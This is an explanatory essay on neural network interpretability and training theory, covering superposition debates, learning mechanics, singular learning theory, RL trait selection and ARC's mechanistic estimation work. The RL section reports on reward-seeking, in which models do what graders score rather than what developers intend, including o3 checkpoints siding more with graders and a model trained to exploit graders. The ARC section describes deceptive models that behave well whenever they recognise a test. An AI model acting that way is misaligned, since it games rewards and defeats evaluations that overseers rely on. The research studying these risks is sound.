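| Shone and Dunlap, 2026 | Llama 3.1 8B | Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of samples or fewer |

Cammarata credits better tools and newer models for the change, but part of it also comes from asking a different question. A person who read only the passages that activate the "John" neuron would give it a low score, whereas Shone and Dunlap ask what the neuron adds. Their question is reasonable for a part of a mechanism, but because it is a different question, the early results weren't simply mistakes.

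### How the field replied

Several researchers thought the excitement excessive. According to *Media Monitor*, *MIT Technology Review* quoted Chris Potts of Stanford as saying the essay was little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals. Nanda found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall picture. Hilton's objection concerns a different quantity from Cammarata's. A researcher can have good labels for 90% of the parts and still understand very little of what they do together, as Jonas and Kording showed with the microprocessor. Cammarata accepts that combinations of neurons remain an open question.

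inneratom-ai, whose 23-model comparison showed that larger models need more neurons per token, also questioned how Tigges and colleagues had counted. Their model is a mixture of experts, which sends each token to a few of its many groups of neurons, plus one group that is always on. The figure of 92.2% of activations that they could remove left out the always-on group. If it is included, the model needs about 12% of its active neurons to stay within the same rise in loss, compared with the 7.8% in the original result. In two other models of this type, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the way the model sorts tokens among the groups, though inneratom-ai hasn't yet checked this in the model that Tigges and colleagues used.

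The largest Gemma 3 model needs about 286,000 neurons per token by this measure, while circuits that control one behaviour can have about a hundred. The first number is larger because keeping a model's predictions on all kinds of text almost unchanged takes far more of the network than controlling one behaviour. The smaller number is the relevant one for investigating a particular behaviour, but anyone who wants to rule out every dangerous behaviour has to deal with the larger one.

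In a pseudonymous reply, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asked which texts the neuron results came from. Developers want interpretability partly for unfamiliar situations, so testingthewaters proposed testing it on gibberish, malicious prompts and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself. They also suggested a standard, that an explanation should tell us more about what a model will do than reading the prompt would. Accuracy on ordinary passages doesn't show that an explanation meets this standard.

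Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, suggests a way to keep part of the theory. Linsefors expects a well-trained model near its full capacity to compress features in the running total but not in its neurons. The running total needs compression more because all layers share it and it usually has several times fewer dimensions than one layer has neurons. Superposition in both places would create too much interference, and correcting the errors would probably not be worthwhile. This fits the toy model well, since its narrow layer resembles the running total. If Linsefors is right, researchers were right to look for overlapping features in the running total but should not have assumed that neurons have them too.

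Compression in the running total still assumes that features are directions, which Hewitt (2026) challenges in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*. Hewitt used gradient descent to find a single steering vector that produces four different behaviours in a language model, depending on how strongly it is applied. In a second experiment, two vectors each steered the model towards a different task, but their sum steered it towards an unrelated third task.

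The pentagon reproduces something like the second result, because features 1 and 3 add up to a weaker version of feature 2. It can't reproduce the first, because in the toy model without a bias, doubling an activation doubles every output, so strengthening a feature never turns it into a different one. Hewitt searched for these vectors deliberately, and a model in ordinary use may never produce them. He responds that nobody has defined which vectors are natural, and that vectors found this way steer better than the more familiar kinds. He also accepts that some directions may behave simply. His results are a warning for neurons as well as SAEs, since Shone and Dunlap treat each neuron as a small steering vector that the context switches on.

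### Misled, or tested too late

No one disputes the toy model's mathematical result that storing features in overlapping directions lowers the loss when features are sparse and dimensions are scarce. The weak step was to conclude that InceptionV1's confusing neurons must be an example of superposition. Flaws in the architecture and poor visualization could also make neurons look confusing, and researchers had few reasons to look for such alternatives once they had an elegant explanation.

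In 2022 researchers changed a language model's activation function, and the share of neurons for which a person could quickly find a clear explanation rose from 35% to 60%. The researchers acknowledged that the change may have hidden other features, but it showed that design choices partly determined how many neurons were confusing. A search of language models the following year found clear examples of neurons with one meaning, as well as apparent superposition. Neither result refuted the theory, but both were reasons to keep testing neurons alongside SAEs.

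The more serious failure was in how the field checked its progress. SAE training optimises reconstruction and sparsity, so improving them showed mainly that the training worked. The most informative tests were comparisons, for example with an ordinary probe, a network with random weights or the original neurons. None of these needed an SAE with millions of features, and researchers could have run all of them on the small models of 2023. The results on probes and random networks came in early 2025, more than a year after the first SAE features had attracted wide attention, and the direct comparison with neurons came a year after that.

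So the theory was tested too late rather than misleading the field, at least for the running total, where it may still be right. The case that theory misled the field looks stronger for neurons. But describing more neurons in 2020 wouldn't necessarily have prevented the mistake. If Cammarata's new account is correct, he and Olah were describing neurons when they misread the car circuit. They had one example and needed a rival explanation to test it against.

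The field is also changing direction for other reasons. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Anthropic's team has moved away from its long-term plan to decompose models completely, towards research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey mostly cites the growing need to investigate and monitor misbehaving models, not disappointment with SAEs.

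Most of the new evidence on neurons dates from October and November 2026. inneratom-ai plans a labelling study to test Cammarata's 90% estimate. A stronger test of superposition would repeat, on language models, the experiment that covered a 300-fold range of sizes, and have people judge the neurons without knowing which model they came from. Cammarata's account would gain a lot of support if neurons in the smaller models became coarser. If they became unrelated mixtures instead, the pentagon would still be the better description.

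## Learning mechanics and other theories of training

The theorists who studied modular addition and superposition each explained one phenomenon in small networks. In April 2026, Simon and thirteen colleagues argued that results like these are early pieces of a general theory, and they proposed calling it learning mechanics. In this theory, a network moves through the space of possible weights, the slope of the loss acts as the force, and the network comes to rest where the loss is low.

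### Five lines of evidence

| Line of evidence | Example | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Solvable cases | Theorists can calculate exactly how a network without non-linear steps trains | A general solvable model that is non-linear in both its weights and its data |
| Simplifying limits | Infinitely wide networks are easier to analyse than finite ones | Proof that real networks approximate infinite ones |
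| Empirical laws | Loss falls as a power of compute, data and model size | A way to calculate the power in advance |
| Separable settings | A learning rate chosen on a small model works on a large one | A full account of why this works at practical sizes |
| Universal behaviour | Image generators of different designs make nearly the same image from the same noise | An agreed way to measure similarity |

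Work on the limit of infinite width showed that a very wide network trains in one of two ways, depending on how strongly the designer scales down its output. In "lazy" training, each weight barely changes, but the many tiny changes add up to a new output. In "rich" training, the weights change a lot and the neurons specialise. The same contrast appears in finite networks. When researchers trained 200 neurons to imitate a network of three neurons, one scaling made the neurons turn towards the three directions they had to learn. Another left them almost where they started, although the loss still fell. This matters for interpretability because a lazy network solves its task without learning new features, so a descriptive study would find little in it to describe.

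Another example is the edge of stability. Near the bottom of a valley in the loss, with curvature $h$, a step of gradient descent moves a weight from a distance $w$ to

$$w - \eta h w = (1-\eta h)\,w$$

If the learning rate $\eta$ times the curvature $h$ is greater than 2, each step overshoots the minimum and ends further from it than it began. Training should therefore fail when the curvature exceeds $2/\eta$, which is 200 for a learning rate of 0.01. Researchers found instead that the curvature rises to about $2/\eta$ and stays there. Theorists later explained that it stops rising because the overshooting pushes the weights towards flatter regions.

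Researchers found this regularity by measuring networks and developed the theory afterward. Simon and colleagues compare such laws to Kepler's and encourage theorists to look for more through experiments. A good part of learning mechanics therefore also starts from description, but it describes quantities like curvature rather than circuits.

Theorists have worked on neural networks since the middle of the last century without finding a general theory. Simon and colleagues argue that this doesn't show there is none, because deep learning has only worked well for a short time, the field has attracted many more people, and major sciences have usually taken several decades to develop. The first reason is the best one, because nobody could have measured the regularities of large networks before those networks existed. The third is true but not much comfort to alignment researchers. Simon and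 colleagues list ten open problems that they expect a theory to solve within the next decade, including how to define a feature.

### A network that learns one thing at a time

The best-known solvable case is the linear network, which leaves out the non-linear function that each neuron normally applies. A two-layer linear network computes $W_2W_1x$. Multiplying two tables of weights gives a third, so the network can compute only what one layer can, which excludes XOR. Its training is still interesting because the loss depends on products of weights.

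In 2014 Andrew Saxe and colleagues showed that, under certain assumptions, this training splits into separate modes. Each mode pairs a pattern in the inputs with a pattern in the outputs, and its strength $s$ measures how closely the data link the two. In data about living things, for example, the difference between animals and plants would usually be a stronger mode than the difference between two kinds of finch, because it affects more properties.

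Each mode has one effective weight in each layer, $u$ and $v$, and the network has learned the mode when their product, $a = uv$, equals $s$. The mode's share of the loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(s-uv)^2$. If the steps are very small, gradient descent changes the weights according to

$$\tau\frac{du}{dt} = v(s-a), \qquad \tau\frac{dv}{dt} = u(s-a)$$

where $\tau$ sets the time scale. Since $a$ is a product, its rate of change is $u\,dv/dt + v\,du/dt$. If $u$ and $v$ start out equal, they stay equal, and therefore

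$$\tau\frac{da}{dt} = (u^2+v^2)(s-a) = 2a(s-a)$$

Growth is slow at first because $a$ is small, then fast, then slow again as $a$ approaches $s$. If $a$ starts at $a_0$, the solution is

$$a(t) = \frac{s}{1+\left(\frac{s}{a_0}-1\right)e^{-2st/\tau}}$$

Take two modes, with $s=4$ and $s=1$, that both start at $a_0 = 0.01$:

| Time | $a$ when $s=4$ | $a$ when $s=1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
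| $0.5\tau$ | 0.48 | 0.03 |
| $\tau$ | 3.53 | 0.07 |
| $2\tau$ | 4.00 | 0.36 |
| $3\tau$ | 4.00 | 0.80 |
| $4\tau$ | 4.00 | 0.97 |

The network learns the stronger mode first. A mode is half learned after

$$t_{1/2} = \frac{\tau}{2s}\ln\left(\frac{s}{a_0}-1\right)$$

which is $0.75\tau$ for the strong mode and $2.30\tau$ for the weak one. By time $\tau$, the network has learned 88% of the first and 7% of the second, and the total loss has dropped from about 8.5 to about 0.5. If both modes start at 0.0001, the half-way times are $1.32\tau$ and $4.61\tau$, so smaller starting weights separate the stages further.

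Similar stages appear in nonlinear networks, such as those Kunin and colleagues trained on modular addition. The calculation explains how a network can seem to learn something suddenly even though its training rule never changes. But it assumes that the inputs are uncorrelated and equally variable, and that the starting weights line up with the modes. Neither assumption holds for a language model, and nobody has a list of a language model's modes.

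### Choosing a learning rate for a model too large to test

The learning rate, $\eta$, is the size of each training step. Training is slow if the learning rate is too small and fails if it is too large, so developers try several values. Doing this with their largest models is too expensive, and with the usual settings the best learning rate for a small model is too large for a wide one.

A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose a neuron adds up $n$ inputs $x_i$, each multiplied by a weight. If $g$ is the slope of the loss with respect to this sum $z$, one step changes each weight by $-\eta g x_i$, and the sum by

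$$\Delta z = -\eta g \sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i^2$$

If the inputs have a typical size of 1, this change is about $-\eta g n$. In a network 32 times as wide, the sum would therefore change 32 times as much in a single step, unless the designer divides the learning rate by 32. The right correction depends on the layer and the training method. Greg Yang and Edward Hu worked out a complete set of corrections, called the maximal update parameterization, that keeps features changing at a useful rate however wide the network is. They also showed that every workable set leads to either lazy or rich training at infinite width.

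With these corrections, the best learning rate stays nearly constant as transformers get wider. In 2022 Yang and colleagues tuned a model with 40 million weights and used its settings to train a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion. Their version did better than the published one, and the tuning took 7% as much compute as the training run.

Learning-rate transfer is the best answer to the objection that theorists study systems too simple to help us understand language models. Simon and colleagues concede that a theory of a whole language model would take a long time, and hope for "local theories" of particular pieces. Learning-rate transfer is one such theory, and developers can use it without understanding anything else about the model. The mathematics applies strictly only at infinite width, however. Whether transfer works in practice depends on how quickly the best learning rate stops changing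 as networks widen, which theorists have only partly explained. Transfer also makes training cheaper without showing what the model has learned, so its direct value for alignment is small.

### Averages, and what they leave out

Simon and colleagues think a theory that tracks every weight in a practical network is close to hopeless. They prefer to work with averages, just as physicists predict the pressure of a gas without tracking each molecule.

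This is a sensible way to build a theory, but alignment researchers often worry about exceptions. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in a million conversations, and each such answer adds 10 to the loss for that conversation. The average loss rises by 0.00001, too little for any scaling law to reveal. Simon and colleagues also expect their theory to break down in many small, handcrafted or otherwise special cases. A mechanism that a model rarely uses could easily be one of them.

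They also concede that learning mechanics will be "too low-level" to answer important questions about meaning on its own. To illustrate the difficulty, they ask the reader to write down a formula that distinguishes dogs from cats using pixel values. Equations like the one for $a$ describe how fast a network learns a mode of strength 4, whatever the mode represents.

This is partly why proponents of learning mechanics compare it to physics and interpretability to biology. They also include a psychology of networks, which studies a model's abilities, personality and goals. Interpretability researchers would find phenomena worth explaining, as they did with modular addition and induction heads. Learning mechanics researchers would test the assumptions behind interpretability, such as that features are directions or that a circuit occupies a small part of the network, and work out when training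 produces such features and circuits.

For now, descriptive work on network internals is helping theory more than theory is helping descriptive work. Morwani and colleagues derived a mechanism that others had described, but Simon and colleagues still list the formal definition of features, and the conditions under which the usual assumptions hold, as an open problem. Such theory would have been valuable before researchers built sparse autoencoders on the assumption of superposition.

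### The cuckoo and its host

Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher, draws a different lesson from biology. The geneticist Theodosius Dobzhansky wrote that nothing in biology makes sense except in the light of evolution. Saphra told Quanta Magazine (2025) that nothing in AI makes sense except in the light of stochastic gradient descent, which is gradient descent using a small sample of the data at each step. On this view, researchers should explain a mechanism by how training produced it. In *Interpretability Creationism*, an essay in The Gradient, Saphra criticises methods that look only at the finished model, arguing that without the model's history it is "difficult to distinguish a pleasing story from a useful analysis".

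*Interpretability Creationism* uses the example of the cuckoo, which lays its eggs in other birds' nests. For centuries, Europeans thought the host bird was honoured to feed its guest. Once people considered how the cuckoo's behaviour had evolved, they could see the host as a dupe.

The example supports Saphra less than it seems to. In 1788, seventy-one years before the *Origin*, Edward Jenner described how a newly hatched cuckoo pushes the host's own chicks out of the nest. Careful observation was enough to discredit the pleasing story. Darwin's theory later explained why such an arrangement could arise and last.

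Researchers can find out what a part of a network does now by intervening on the finished model, but they need the model's training history to learn why the part is there and whether a different training run would produce it again. According to Audible's summary of the podcast interview *Training Is Nothing Like Learning with Naomi Saphra (Harvard)*, Saphra believes that many structures in trained models are vestigial, meaning that they mattered early in training and do nothing by the end. Ablating a part of the finished model could show that it does nothing now, but researchers would need copies of the network from earlier in training to show that it once had a function.

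The developers of several open models, including the Pythia family, have released checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved throughout training. A researcher who has described a circuit in the final model can use them to check when the circuit appeared and whether the behaviour appeared with it, as Nanda and colleagues did for modular addition. This work describes how a model changes during training, and it doesn't require a mathematical theory. Outside researchers can't do it for Claude or ChatGPT, because they don't have the checkpoints.

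### Counting the ways a network can change without getting worse

Developmental interpretability combines Saphra's interest in how models develop during training with the mathematics of singular learning theory. The statistician Sumio Watanabe developed this theory for models in which different weights can produce exactly the same behaviour. Researchers in developmental interpretability study how structures form inside a network as it trains, and expect many to form in distinct stages.

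The theory's central quantity is the local learning coefficient, $\lambda$. Take all the settings of the weights near the trained ones whose loss is within a small amount $\epsilon$ of the trained loss. Leaving out a logarithmic factor, the volume of this region shrinks as

$$V(\epsilon) \propto \epsilon^{\lambda}$$

when $\epsilon$ gets smaller. With two weights and a loss of $u^2+v^2$, the region is a disc whose area is proportional to $\epsilon$, so $\lambda = 1$. If the loss is $(u+v)^2$, raising $u$ and lowering $v$ by the same amount changes nothing. The region is then a strip whose width is proportional to $\sqrt{\epsilon}$, so $\lambda = \tfrac{1}{2}$. Making $\epsilon$ a hundred times smaller shrinks the disc a hundredfold but the strip only tenfold. The coefficient thus measures how many directions the data really pin down. A low value means, as *Understanding AI from the Inside*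 (2026) explains, that many nearby settings work about as well, so the solution is simpler than its number of weights suggests.

This matters when several solutions fit the data equally well. *Patterning* (2026) explains that the coefficient then determines which algorithm a Bayesian learner favours. Such a learner weighs every setting of the weights by how well it fits the data, and with $n$ examples it prefers, approximately, the solution with the lowest value of

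$$nL + \lambda \ln n$$

where $L$ is the loss. Suppose that one solution has $L=0.5$ and $\lambda=10$, while a more accurate but more complex one has $L=0.4$ and $\lambda=30$. With 1,000 examples the totals are about 569 and 607, so the learner prefers the simple solution. With 2,000 they are about 1,076 and 1,028, and it switches to the complex one. Developmental interpretability looks for switches like this during training. But gradient descent isn't Bayesian learning, and the amount of data a learner has seen isn't the same as the number of steps it has taken. Whether the theory describes real training is an empirical question.

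In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (November 2026), Ji, Wang and Sun tested whether it does in Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion weights and 154 public checkpoints. They chose a task with a known algorithm, predicting the next closing bracket in a string of nested brackets. Using only interventions, they first identified a circuit of 26 components among the model's 144 attention heads and MLPs. Some of these components keep track of which brackets are open. Removing the directions that carry this information reduced accuracy from 61.4% to 14.8%, while removing random sets of directions hardly affected it.

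Ji and colleagues then compared this description with the geometry. Researchers normally estimate $\lambda$ by moving the weights at random near their trained values and averaging the rise in loss. The team found that, in this model, the standard procedure moves each weight by several times its typical size and changes what the model predicts. When they restricted the movements to preserve its predictions, the estimate depended almost entirely on curvature, or how steeply the loss rises when a component's weights move.

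In the final model, removing components with higher coefficients generally had a larger effect, with a rank correlation of 0.64. Changes in a component's curvature between checkpoints also correlated with changes in the effect of removing it, with a median correlation of 0.51. However, each component's curvature agreed almost as well (0.50) with the median effect across all components, so the curvature was mostly following a trend that the whole model shared.

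A count of constrained directions, which is closer to what $\lambda$ is supposed to measure, was more specific to each component. But for the 26 components of the circuit, it hardly tracked changes in their effect (0.09). These components grew more important by acting more strongly along directions that the data already constrained, so the count would not be expected to change.

Developers would like a measurement that reveals a new mechanism before anyone has described it. In this test, the count largely failed to detect the growth of a mechanism that researchers already knew about. When Ji and colleagues switched from artificial strings to brackets in natural text, the correlation in the final model fell from 0.64 to 0.16, although they hadn't identified the circuit for such text. The test covered only one model and one task, and other groups have applied related methods to models with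 up to 9 billion weights. But Ji and colleagues could check the theory only because they had described a circuit first.

### When reward-seeking should spread

Another group of theorists avoids the problem of meaning by starting with traits people can already recognise in a model's behaviour. They study reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Alignment researchers worry that this teaches reward-seeking, in which a model predicts what the grader will score highly and does that, even when its developers or users want something else.

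In December 2026 Teun van der Weij and colleagues published Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for explaining why some traits become more common during RL. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces it as a way to measure training pressures that researchers have mostly argued about in words. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

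A calculation cruder than the framework itself makes this plausible. Suppose training consists of 10,000 successful attempts spread evenly over 10 kinds of task. A trick that works for only one kind is reinforced at most 1,000 times. With 1,000 kinds of task, it is reinforced at most 10 times. A habit of asking what the grader rewards could help in all 10,000 attempts in both cases.

*Physics of RL*, an earlier and separate toy model, leads to the same hypothesis. In that model, reward-seeking can take over even if it is very rare at the start, as long as the training is varied enough. The boundary between runs where it takes over and runs where it doesn't is nearly a straight line when the starting rate and the variety are plotted on logarithmic scales. So if the starting rate falls by a given percentage, variety must rise by a roughly fixed percentage for reward-seeking to still take over.

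This argument applies to every trait that earns reward across all training tasks, including some that developers want, such as checking one's work. Seeking reward has an advantage over honest effort only where graders reward something other than what their designers intended. Developers also can't simply make training less varied, because they rely on variety to give models general abilities. If the prediction is right, improving the graders may be the better remedy.

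There is evidence that reward-seeking can grow during RL. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) studied four checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 without safety training. It tested how strongly each checkpoint's behaviour depended on what it believed its grader wanted, and found that later checkpoints sided with the grader more. To check the method, the researchers also applied it to an open model trained to exploit its graders. Apollo Research reports that the average shift in the grader's favour was 86% for this model, compared with 33% for the unmodified version.

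In the o3 run, a trait became more common over time, but the researchers compared stages of a single run and didn't vary the mix of tasks. A direct test would train copies of one model with equal compute, some on few kinds of task and others on many, then measure reward-seeking in each. Unlike a theory of how language models represent meaning, this prediction could be disproved within weeks using models that researchers already have.

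## Explanations as estimates: the Alignment Research Center's programme

Theories of training mostly predict averages, which can hide a model's rare failures. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Paul Christiano heads, wants to use a particular model's weights to deduce how often it will fail. This is the clearest theory-first programme aimed at alignment. ARC's researchers first defined what an explanation of a network has to achieve, and are now looking for methods that meet the definition.

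ARC defines an explanation of a trained model as a mechanistic estimate of its loss, or of a closely related number such as its accuracy. An estimate is mechanistic if it follows deductively from the structure of the model, without generalising from sampled outputs. A mechanistic estimate can still be bad. For example, if a model has to choose one of ten numbers, anyone can make the mechanistic estimate that it is 10% accurate without looking at the weights.

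In the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025), explanations are texts in a formal language that an algorithm would read to produce the estimate. Human understanding isn't the goal, so an explanation could be as long and as unreadable as the network.

### Why ARC distrusts samples

The usual way to find out how often a model misbehaves is to run it on many inputs and count the failures. If it misbehaves once in a billion runs, this takes about a billion runs. Even that wouldn't be enough for a deceptive model, which behaves well whenever it recognises a test. The Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (2026) gives this as a reason to study internals, since a highly intelligent system may not be fooled by situations staged to tempt it.

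ARC's rule is never to assume that a network behaves on untested inputs as it does on tested ones. Suppose a network takes 20-bit inputs, a simple analysis of its weights suggests an average output of 0, and it outputs 1 on all 100 inputs someone tries. A statistician would conclude that the average is close to 1, but a mechanistic estimator keeps 0 as its estimate for the untested inputs and returns $100/2^{20}$, or about 0.0001.

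This seems perverse, because the statistician would be right about most networks. ARC answers that if the network always outputs 1, there is a reason, and the estimator should have to work from that reason. The caution makes more sense for a deceptive model, because it would also give a hundred good answers in a test.

Knowing the structure can also greatly reduce the number of samples needed. Suppose a model causes a catastrophe only if three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. Someone who knows this can estimate each probability from about a million samples and multiply them to get $10^{-18}$. Estimating the probability by sampling catastrophes directly would take about $10^{18}$ samples. But if the three conditions always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times higher. A mechanistic estimate can therefore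 be falsely reassuring if its makers have missed some structure.

### Counting what is still surprising

A proof wouldn't have this weakness, but the Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) argues that proofs about large networks are unworkable. A proof has to allow for every way the parts of a network might interact. To prove something about one of InceptionV1's curve detectors, for example, researchers would have to show that no other neuron cancels its input. In practice they assume none does unless somebody finds one. ARC calls an argument of this kind a heuristic explanation. Researchers who use one assume no structure by default and revise their conclusion when someone points some out.

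ARC needed a way to tell a good heuristic explanation from a bad one, and proposed surprise accounting:

$$\text{total surprise} = \text{surprise of the explanation} + \text{surprise given the explanation}$$

Both terms are in bits. One is the number of yes-or-no facts about the network that the explanation has to assume, at one bit each. The other measures how unlikely the behaviour still looks given the explanation.

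ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs, which outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations. If each output were a coin toss, this would carry 256 bits of surprise. But the last gate is an OR, which is TRUE three quarters of the time on random inputs, so each output carries only $\log_2(1/0.75) \approx 0.415$ bits. Further patterns link the circuit's two halves:

| Explanation | Its own surprise | What remains | Total |
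|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also, the NOT gates in the two halves follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also, each AND in one half matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

Together, the patterns show that one half of the circuit is the exact negation of the other, and a statement or its negation is always true. When researchers first notice the pattern of NOT gates, it reduces the total by less than a tenth of a bit, and it becomes valuable only once they also see the pattern of ANDs and ORs. Similarly, a partial description of a network may be correct but explain very little.

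Surprise accounting also gives a criterion for when to stop explaining a network. Training selects the network's weights from a huge number of possibilities, and the amount of selection can be measured in bits. ARC considers a network fully understood when the total surprise is no greater than the amount of selection that produced the network.

### The matching sampling principle

Since 2025 ARC has concentrated on a more practical test, which compares mechanistic estimates with estimates made by sampling, using the same amount of computation. The matching sampling principle is ARC's conjecture that a mechanistic method can always do at least as well as sampling.

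More precisely, let $M_\theta(c,x)$ be the output of a network with weights $\theta$, where $c$ is a context, such as a question about the network, and $x$ is a random input. The conjecture says that every type of network has an estimator $G$, and every setting of the weights has an explanation $\pi$, at most about as long as the weights, for which

$$\mathbb{E}_c\left[\left(G(\theta,\pi,c,\varepsilon) - \mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\right)^2\right] \le \varepsilon^2\, \mathbb{E}_c\left[\text{Var}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\right]$$

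The right-hand side is the average squared error from sampling $1/\varepsilon^2$ inputs, and $G$ may take only about as long as that sampling would. The context is needed because without it, the explanation could simply contain the one number that $G$ has to estimate.

$G$ must also be mechanistic, but ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Random sampling meets the other conditions, so everything interesting about the conjecture depends on this undefined term. ARC's researchers reply that they agree well enough on what counts as mechanistic for the idea to guide their work.

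They believe the conjecture because large coincidences usually have causes. Suppose a simple analysis predicts that a circuit with 100 input bits outputs 1 half the time, but the true figure is 49%, a gap too large to be chance. Perhaps only ten of the bits affect the output, and 49% of their 1,024 combinations happen to give 1. The explanation would then be a list of those ten bits, and the estimator would use it to check only their combinations.

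An explanation that exists but that nobody can find would be useless. ARC therefore has a second version of the conjecture, in which another algorithm builds the explanation while the network trains, using about as much computing time as the training. If it used exactly as much, the total computing time would double.

### Three networks that find the second-largest number

ARC released AlgZoo in January 2026 as a challenge to anyone who hopes to understand networks fully. Its researchers have spent the most time on networks that read a list of numbers one at a time and give the position of the second-largest. After each number $x_t$, the network updates its neurons $h_t$ by the rule

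$$h_{t+1} = \text{ReLU}(W h_t + w x_t)$$

where $W$ and $w$ hold learned weights, and a last set of weights turns the final activations into an answer.

| Weights | Length of list | Accuracy | How well ARC understands it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | About one error in 13,000 | Fully |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | More or less |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | Partly |

The smallest network has two neurons, and the easiest version to follow is one that ARC's researchers wrote by hand. After the first number, the neurons hold $\text{ReLU}(x_0)$ and $\text{ReLU}(-x_0)$, whose difference is $x_0$. After the second, they hold $\text{ReLU}(x_1-x_0)$ and $\text{ReLU}(x_0-x_1)$. The positive neuron shows which number is larger, and the other number is the answer.

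The trained network does nearly the same thing. Its decision depends on the sign of $a_0x_0 - a_1x_1$, where the coefficients vary with the region of the plane that contains the two numbers. In most regions the signs and sizes of the weights guarantee the right answer. In two regions the answer is right only if $a_0$ and $a_1$ are equal, and they differ by about one part in $2^{11}$, or 2,048. This tilts the network's boundary very slightly away from the line $x_0 = x_1$. The network gets the pairs in between wrong, which is a fraction

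$$\frac{1}{2\pi \times 2^{11}} \approx \frac{1}{13{,}000}$$

of all pairs, very close to the error rate that the researchers measured. Tens of thousands of samples would give a similar estimate, but the deduction takes only a handful of operations.

The explanation uses 14 bits for the signs and sizes of the weights, 4 for checks in the easy regions, and 22, more than half the total, for the two near-equalities that determine how rare the errors are. The total of about 40 bits plausibly matches the selection that training applied, so ARC counts the network as fully understood.

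Checking every region doesn't work for longer lists, because the number of regions grows exponentially. For the 32-weight network, the researchers used approximate symmetries to reduce the work and roughly matched the efficiency of sampling. They also hand-built an improved version that is 99.99% accurate.

In the 432-weight network, they looked for features and circuits much as the Circuits researchers had. One of its 16 neurons stores the largest number before the latest one, and another stores how much the latest number raised that maximum. Others measure how far the latest number falls below the maximum, in some cases with one earlier number left out. Leaving a number out is a clever way to solve the task. In the list 0.5, 1.2, 0.9, removing 1.2 lowers the maximum to 0.9, the second-largest number, while removing either of the others leaves the maximum at 1.2.

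Using this idea, the researchers handwrote a network with 22 neurons that is 99% accurate, but they couldn't match most of the trained neurons to the handwritten ones. Eleven of the 16 trained neurons are mostly more densely connected, and the errors in the approximations grow as the neurons get more complicated. The researchers discovered several real mechanisms by the standards of natural history, but they haven't explained the network by ARC's definition because they can't derive the 95.3% figure from those mechanisms.

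ARC challenged others to design a method that estimates this network's accuracy as efficiently as sampling does. Sampling is hard to beat. Running 10,000 random lists through the network takes about 29 million multiplications, which a laptop can do in well under a second, and typically gives the accuracy to within 0.2 percentage points.

No one appears to have published a method that meets the challenge. Martin Keane, an outside reader, partly analysed the network and found that it becomes 100% accurate when all but the two largest numbers are set to zero, which suggests that its mistakes come from interference by the smaller ones. It also behaves quite differently depending on whether the largest number comes before or after the second-largest. Removing almost any neuron greatly reduces its accuracy. Keane's description is informative, but it doesn't include an estimate of the network's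 accuracy.

### Networks that have learned nothing yet

ARC has made more progress on untrained networks, whose weights are random. Its *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) compares the untrained case to the base case of a proof by induction. Every network starts out random, so if researchers could estimate its behaviour then and update the estimate after each step of training, they would have an estimate for the trained network.

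The networks are multilayer perceptrons, plain stacks of layers without attention, and the task is to estimate their average output on inputs drawn from a bell curve. For a single ReLU neuron whose input $z$ has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the answer is a formula:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{ReLU}(z)] = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \approx 0.399$$

Sampling would need about 3,400 runs to typically get within 0.01 of this. In deeper layers the formula is only approximate, because the inputs no longer exactly follow a bell curve and the neurons are correlated.

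Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, correct for this with cumulants, which are numbers that summarise a distribution. The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order cumulants are the variances and covariances. Higher-order cumulants are zero for a bell curve, so they measure how far a distribution departs from one. Cumulant propagation calculates each layer's cumulants from those of the layer before, up to a chosen order $K$, without running any inputs through the network.

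In a network with $n$ neurons per layer, the squared error shrinks in proportion to $1/n^K$. Wu and colleagues proved that, for a fixed depth and when the required accuracy is high enough, their best method is faster than sampling by a factor proportional to $n$. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but their experiments used ReLU. At a width of 256, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The method often takes longer to run than sampling because nobody has optimised the code.

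The result on rare events matters most for alignment. The researchers estimated how often an output would exceed a high threshold, using about as much computation as 5,695 samples. That many samples would be nearly useless for estimating the probability of events much rarer than 1 in 5,695, but their method's error stayed below 30% for events a hundred times rarer, about 1 in 570,000.

Depth remains a problem. In 2026 ARC and the contest platform AIcrowd offered prizes for better methods, including ones based on sampling. The Phase 1 networks had 32 layers, and AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* reports that the best methods tended to be variations of sampling. *A technique census of Phase 1*, a participant's survey, concludes that cumulant methods couldn't compete with sampling on these networks. It cites another participant's tests of ARC's third-order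 method, in which the error grew about 3-fold, 8-fold and 12-fold over successive doublings of depth. The census covers only published methods, and the contestants at the top of the leaderboard had published nothing.

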